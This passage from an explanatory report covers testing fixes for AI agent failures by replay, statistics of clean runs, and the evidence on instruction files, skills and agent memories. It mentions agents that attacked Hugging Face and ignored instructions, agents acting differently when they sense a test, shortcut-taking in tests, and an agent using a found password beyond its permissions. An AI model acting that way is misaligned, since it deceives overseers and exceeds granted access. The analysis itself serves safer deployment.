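A replay rebuilds the situation before a failure and lets the agent try again. A basic version has four steps.

1. Restore the files, messages and tools to their state just before things went wrong.
2. Let the same model continue from there many times, with nothing changed.
3. Do the same again with the proposed remedy in place.
4. Compare how often the agent fails in the two sets of runs.

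The unchanged runs are necessary because agents behave somewhat randomly, and many failed runs succeed on a second try without any help. A tester who ran only the corrected version would credit the correction with those successes. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random points and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% succeeded. *MASIF* (2026), a study of teams of agents, found that 42.1% of failed runs on one set of mathematics problems succeeded after an unchanged replay, and that correcting the suspected mistake brought no clear further benefit.

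A replay shows whether a remedy works in the original situation. A tester also needs to try new situations to learn whether the remedy is worth sharing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for explanations of why agents had failed at tasks such as coding and spreadsheet work. For example, if the explanation is that an agent computes a result but stops before saving the file, the system builds different tasks that also require a saved file and checks whether the same agent makes the same mistake.

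They tested 119 explanations. For 48 of them, the mistake did not recur in any new task. Only 20 met the standard for a general habit of the agent, which required the mistake to recur in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. For another 26, the mistake recurred less often, and 25 had too few new tasks for a verdict. An explanation that fails this test may still be right about the original task. The failures were also ordinary ones, not cases of agents breaking their limits. Still, an editor who turns one failure into a general rule about agents is likely to be wrong.

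### How many runs are enough

Suppose that an agent repeats a refund in 2% of runs, and that the team installs a remedy that does nothing. The chance of 50 clean runs in a row is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. The team would quite often celebrate a useless fix. About 150 clean runs are needed to bring that chance below 5%.

If nobody knows the original failure rate, there is a convenient rule for what a clean series shows. Find the failure rate p at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

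(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Chance that a useless fix passes, if the failure rate is 2% | Upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 15% |
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

For a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 clean runs. At $2 each, they cost $6,000, which is a small expense for an agent that handles payments but far too much for one that books meeting rooms.

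Comparing the two sets of runs directly takes more work. If the remedy does nothing, each failure is equally likely to occur in either set, so the chance that five failures all occur in the unchanged set is 1 in 32, or about 3%. At a failure rate of 2%, it takes about 250 unchanged runs to see five failures, and the comparison needs another 250 runs with the remedy.

The team can avoid most of this effort if it knows what triggers the failure. Say the payment service times out in 4% of runs, and the agent repeats the refund in half of those. If the testers make the service time out every time, the failure rate rises from 2% to 50%, and a useless fix has only a 3% chance of passing five runs. However, this tests the fix only against timeouts. If impatient customers were the real cause, five clean runs would not show whether the fix works when a customer is impatient.

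### Where replay misleads

The rebuilt situation may differ from the real one. Canale and Soulis could check that their simulation reproduced every earlier result exactly, but nobody can restore a real payment service to an earlier state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that some replay studies never measured whether the restored state matched the original. It also warns against changing what the agent remembers while leaving the damage in place. If testers delete the timeout message from the agent's history but leave the extra refund in the accounts, they create a situation that could never have occurred. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether the states match as a separate question, to be settled before anyone argues about causes.

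The test can also be faulty. Huang and colleagues' checks rejected 987 of 1,451 attempts (68%) to build or revise a test task. Most of the rejected tasks had passed a basic trial, in which a correct solution succeeded and doing nothing failed. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. If an agent takes such a shortcut in a replay, the remedy will appear to have worked whether or not it did.

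Models may notice that they are being tested and behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew which test they were taking, had read the paper about it and planned around how they imagined it would be scored. An agent that suspects it is in a replay could likewise behave better than it normally would. Testers can reduce this risk by reusing real inputs instead of inventing tidy ones, and by searching the agent's reasoning text for remarks about being tested. If the agent wrote "this is probably an evaluation" during a clean run, that run is weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

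Some incidents are too big to replay. The Hugging Face break-in involved roughly 1,200 agents on one message board, and access to the model behind most of the attack is now blocked. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Testers could still replay a small part with another model. They could give one agent an impossible task and a server that already contains notes from other agents, and count how often it joins in.

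### Letting unproven lessons circulate

Most lessons will never get 500 runs, so it is sensible to publish them with a confidence grade. Holding back every untested lesson would leave the database nearly empty, and publishing them all as facts would mislead its readers. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying AI failures that grades confidence by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A lesson needs a separate grade for each of the three questions, because the evidence for them can differ a lot.

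Take the advice, from the section on noticing incidents, to give every agent a tool for alerting a person.

| Question | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did agents fail to alert anyone? | Strong | METR's search of its transcripts found three to six agents that considered it and none that did it |
| Was the lack of a tool the cause? | Weak | Some of those few saw no way to report, but others thought it wasn't their job, and nearly all the rest never considered it |
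| Would a tool help? | Untested | It needs a replay with and without the tool |

This exercise makes the advice look less certain, but it is still worth following because the tool takes little effort and does little harm if nobody uses it. As with searches, a lesson is worth acting on if the chance that it is right, times the benefit if it is, outweighs the effort and any harm.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest a cautious starting assumption that only one untested explanation in six holds up elsewhere. On that assumption, a precaution is worth taking only if its benefit, should the explanation be right, is at least six times its cost. Switching an agent to a read-only account may well meet that threshold, but having a person check every finished task often won't, so a deployer should want better evidence before paying for those checks.

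People tend to drop the grade when they copy a lesson into a checklist or a slide. An editor can help preserve the doubt by stating it in the lesson itself, as in "A tool for alerting a person may help, but nobody has tested it." The entry should also name the test that would settle the question, so that a team with time can run it.

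## Lessons written for agents to read

Software can put a stored lesson into an agent's context along with the task, so the agent doesn't have to search for it as a person would. This could keep lessons from going unread. However, agents tend to follow the text they are given, so a lesson that is wrong, out of date or meant for another situation can do more harm than one that nobody reads.

### Files that people write

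The simplest form is the instruction file. A software team keeps a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, alongside its code, and a coding agent loads it at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The developer-written files in the paper's tests averaged 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000. A typical file includes the commands for building and testing the program, the team's coding style and an overview of the code.

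A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the ones that look relevant. This saves space, but agents can again fail to look up the lessons they need. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that agents rarely opened some of the human-written skills it examined, and that poor descriptions made some skills hard to recognize. Even so, the number of skills in public sources rose from 37,000 in January 2026 to about two million, according to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), though the later count probably includes some duplicates.

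### Lessons that agents write for themselves

In other systems, the agent draws lessons from its own past runs. One example is *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). One test task was to find the date of a customer's first purchase from an online shop. Without a memory, the agent looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. The system could learn from a mistake like that in six steps.

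1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The same AI model reads the record of the run and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer.
3. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it explains what to avoid. Here it might write, "Open the full order history before answering questions about past orders."
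4. The system stores the lessons with the original task and deletes nothing.
5. When a new task arrives, the system turns its wording into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored task with the most similar numbers.
6. The lessons from that stored task go into the agent's instructions for the new run. At each step, the agent has to discuss whether to use each lesson before it acts.

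Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a forum. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 500 real software bugs, it rose by 4.6 percentage points with Flash and 3.4 with Pro. With Flash, the system processed only about 4% more text per task, because agents with lessons needed fewer steps. These gains are solid, but developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones.

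Adding lessons from failed runs to the memory also raised success on the shopping tasks, from 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only to 49.7% with both.

The third step deliberately removes context by instructing the model to write lessons that aren't tied to particular websites or requests. The editor in the refund story did much the same. ReasoningBank can probably do this without harm because it stores the original task with each lesson and uses the task to decide when the lesson is relevant.

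### Do instruction files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files, and on 300 tasks from popular repositories without such files. They compared runs with no file, with a file written by an AI model, and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file.

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, while files written by AI models lowered it by 2 points on the first set and by 0.5 on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. But costs rose by 20% to 23% with the AI-written files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

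The agents did pay attention to the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Some of that gap may come from differences between repositories. With a file, agents also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. They did not find the relevant code any sooner, even though most of the files included an overview of it.

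Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and got much the same result. The test covered 17 tasks from three repositories, with 288 scored runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex, OpenAI's agent, solved 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. By Khatri's calculation, the test was too small to reliably detect a 10-point difference, which would take 120 to 200 tasks.

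Khatri also checked whether any missing information would have saved runs that nearly succeeded, and mostly it wouldn't have. In one task, the agent built the whole feature and then introduced a bug that no description of the repository could have prevented.

One line in one file, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, does seem to have helped. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in every prompt, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Only five tasks were involved and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, so it could be chance. Codex showed no such reduction. Still, lessons should contain this kind of information, because someone had found it out by waiting and an agent would struggle to guess it from the code.

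Neither experiment provides much evidence about safety lessons, because both measured whether the agent's code passed its tests. A lesson such as "Never run the cleanup script on the live database" might prevent one disaster in a thousand runs without changing the success rate.

### Skills from people and skills from agents

Skills have done better in tests than instruction files. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of AI models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Models already know a lot about writing code, so the smaller gain there fits the weak results for instruction files. The average gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills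 made no measurable difference.

In another test, three agents wrote their own skills and then did the tasks with only those. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written. Others put so much effort into writing them that they had too little left for the task, or followed their own confident but wrong advice.

Other results for self-written skills are mixed:

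- *SoK* (2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the same benchmark, gives the average loss as only 1.3 points.
- *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that its agents did better with self-created skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones.
- *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, found that self-written skills usually didn't help when the agent had 12 turns to write the skill and solve the problem. It did not examine what happens if agents test and correct their skills over time.

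Timing may explain part of the difference from ReasoningBank. Li and colleagues' agents wrote their advice before attempting the task, so it came from general knowledge rather than experience of the task. ReasoningBank's agents wrote theirs after a run, when they had at least seen what the website did.

Human-written skills also made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill and found that the skill typically prescribed one heavy procedure without specifying when a simpler one would do. These skills had no equivalent of the "Do not apply when" row in the record of the false police tip.

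*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a subtler case. A skill defined when the work was finished, and the agent stopped at that point instead of running its usual checks. Its score fell from 100% to 80%. This was the only one of 49 tasks on which a skill lowered the score, and the result comes from a single pair of runs. But it resembles what Haas and Hansen found among experienced consultants, who may have done worse with the company's documents because they already knew what to do.

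### When a mistake becomes a rule

Agents copy bad examples about as readily as good ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three agents stored their past runs and received the most similar ones as examples for each new task. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong.

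Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to keep. All four started from the same small set of examples.

| What the memory keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an AI judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

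An agent that stored every run did worse than one that kept only its starting examples. In the driving task, the same was true even when an AI judge filtered the runs, because it accepted too many bad ones. The last row shows how much accurate checking helps, but a deployer rarely has a known correct answer to check against.

An inaccurate judge did much less harm to ReasoningBank. On the shopping tasks, its judge was right only 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the success rate hardly changed. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank gives the agent advice it can decline, while Xiong and colleagues' agents were given past answers to imitate. Xiong and colleagues also mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

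*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a slower problem, in which an agent relearns a bad rule from its own past runs. When the agent follows the rule during a task, the system stores a record of that run. The agent can later draw lessons from the record and write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't help, because the records of the runs it influenced are still in memory.

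One study tested several kinds of memory with three openly available models on household, shopping and science tasks, over ten rounds of practice. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the success rate was 53.5% when the memory kept raw records of past runs, 49.0% when it kept rules drawn from them, and 49.3% when it kept both. The best result, 59.9%, came from a system that kept the raw records, wrote new advice for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards.

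Wang and colleagues changed only whether this system kept its advice or discarded it. With Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models, success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7% when the system kept the advice. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%, so the problem may matter less for today's best models.

These results partly contradict Ouyang and colleagues, who found that distilled lessons worked better than raw records. The two groups used different models and tasks, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Wang and colleagues' evidence that errors pass from old rules to new ones is weak. They called a rule suspect if agents did worse on tasks when they had it. They found that new rules were more often suspect if they came from runs that had used a suspect rule, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any error being passed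 on.

In a direct test of wrong advice, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of 30 tasks with no advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with deliberately incorrect advice. The difference between no advice and incorrect advice is about one task, so the main harm of a wrong lesson in this test was that the agent missed the help a correct one would have given.

For safety, the more worrying error is judging runs by the wrong criterion. ReasoningBank's judge decides whether the agent did what the user asked, and its instructions don't mention permissions. If an agent found a stray password and used it to fetch the data a user wanted, the judge could correctly label the run a success, and the system would then store "look for saved credentials when access fails" as a working strategy. Agents with that memory would complete more tasks, but they would also break limits more often. A deployer can reduce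 this risk by adding a second check of how the agent did the task, and by keeping any run that crossed a limit out of the store of good examples.

### Too many lessons, and old ones

An agent reads quickly, but too much advice can still hurt its performance. On the 187 shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues' agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory. Its success rate rose to 49.7% with lessons from the single most similar past task, then fell steadily as more past tasks were added, to 44.4% with four. The drop from one past task to four amounts to about ten shopping tasks, so chance may account for some of it.

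Li and colleagues found something similar with skills. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Skills with exhaustive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact ones. The researchers didn't assign skills to tasks at random, and complicated tasks may need more documentation, but the difference is large.

No single number of past runs is best for every agent. Wang and colleagues' agents did best with five, and worse with one or ten. A deployer has to find the number by testing, and should expect it to change with the model.

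Old entries accumulate in these memories as they do in databases for people. ReasoningBank never deletes anything, although its designers say it could. Files written by people also become outdated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining them like software configuration and gives examples of the problem from its author's own systems, including a guide to a skill library that gave three different counts of the library's skills.

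Automatic deletion can help, but the usual methods are risky for safety lessons. Xiong and colleagues' rule deletes records that the agent has seldom retrieved lately and records that led to poor results. Together with selective storage, it raised performance by 10 points on average compared with keeping everything. But agents seldom retrieve lessons about rare disasters. If an agent risks deleting the wrong backup in one run out of 10,000, a system that deletes any record unused in the last 1,000 runs will probably delete the lesson about backups before an agent needs it. Safety lessons therefore need a person to review and retire them, as described earlier for databases.

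### One entry, thousands of runs

Reading a file costs an agent very little, but acting on it can cost more. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, a developer-written file raised the average cost of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.15 to $1.30. If a mistake costs $500, the file pays for itself by preventing one mistake in every 3,333 tasks. A file about live databases should easily do that, but a file of general remarks on tidy code might not.

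Deployers can also measure whether agents comply. If the file requires agents to run the tests before submitting code, deployers can check the agent log to see whether they did. Deployers can test whether the line helps by running a randomized trial, like the one suggested earlier for engineers' permission requests. If failures continue even though agents follow the line, the lesson is probably wrong or incomplete. If agents don't follow it, the deployer should reword, move or enforce it.

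The drawback is that a false lesson in an instruction file can mislead every agent that reads it. Few of NASA's managers applied anything from its database, so a false entry there couldn't do much harm. Suppose the hospital in the refund story writes its mistaken ban on retries into the file for all its booking agents. If they handle 10,000 bookings a day and 1% run into a brief network fault, the agents will leave 100 patients a day without an appointment by correctly following their instructions.

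Corrections also spread quickly. One edit to a lesson fixes every run that starts afterwards, whereas a company might need months to get its staff to unlearn a habit. A deployer can give a new lesson to 1% of runs first, then extend it to the rest if nothing gets worse.

Tracing the damage is harder, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agent memories may not support incident investigations well enough. A simple remedy is to record which entries were in the agent's context during each run. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the deployer can then list the runs it might have affected and remove any lessons drawn from them. Attackers may also plant false lessons, so a deployer should limit who and what can write to an agent's memory and instruction files.

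### Telling an agent and stopping it

A written lesson works by changing what the agent tries to do, while an enforced limit works whatever the agent tries. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between changing an agent and building systems around it. It compares the first to driver training and the second to speed cameras and roundabouts, and notes that the two kinds of measure often complement each other.

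Even a high compliance rate can be too low if each violation does serious harm. Suppose agents are told not to delete customer records, have 10,000 opportunities a month to do so, and obey 99% of the time. They will delete records 100 times a month. The same failure rate would hardly matter for an instruction about date formats.

Instructions also cover only the cases their writer thought of, whereas a block on all form submissions would have stopped the false police tip even if no one had foreseen it. And agents sometimes disregard even clear instructions, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in.

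Khatri's experiment relied on limits for the same reason. The agents could have spoiled the test by looking up the finished code, so Khatri cut off their network access, removed the login details and deleted the later history of each project. Khatri also blocked the commands for saving and publishing changes to the code. Asking the agents not to cheat would have been easier, but it would have left every good result open to doubt.

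| Measure | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instruction | "The full test suite takes 20 minutes, so run only the tests you need" | Facts, preferences and judgment calls, where a slip costs little | Agents may ignore it or apply it in the wrong place |
| Required confirmation | A person approves any refund above $200 | Actions that are sometimes right but hard to undo | People get tired and approve everything |
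| Removed permission | A read-only account for the live database | Serious harm from an action that the agent's job doesn't require | It also blocks the rare legitimate use, and software flaws can open a way around it |

Confirmations are the hardest of these to get right, because they use up people's attention. If an agent makes 400 refunds a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all takes more than three hours. If only 5% of refunds exceed $200, approving just those takes ten minutes, and the approver has a reasonable chance of still paying attention at the end. When an action is easy to reverse, it may be better to let the agent act and make sure someone can undo it. Chan and colleagues note that rollback tools are useful to a company even if nobody else adopts them.

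Software can only enforce limits that it can check. A program can check whether a refund is above $200, but it can't easily determine whether the customer deserves it. Advice such as "Ask for a photo if the customer's account of the damage is unclear" has to stay in writing.

An enforced limit with no explanation can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. Several of the incidents described earlier began when an agent couldn't complete its task as given. It is better to pair the block with a message that explains it and offers an alternative, such as "This account is read-only by design. If the task needs a change to the database, stop and send a request to the on-call engineer." The block still holds if the agent ignores the message, and an agent that follows it has no reason to look for a password.
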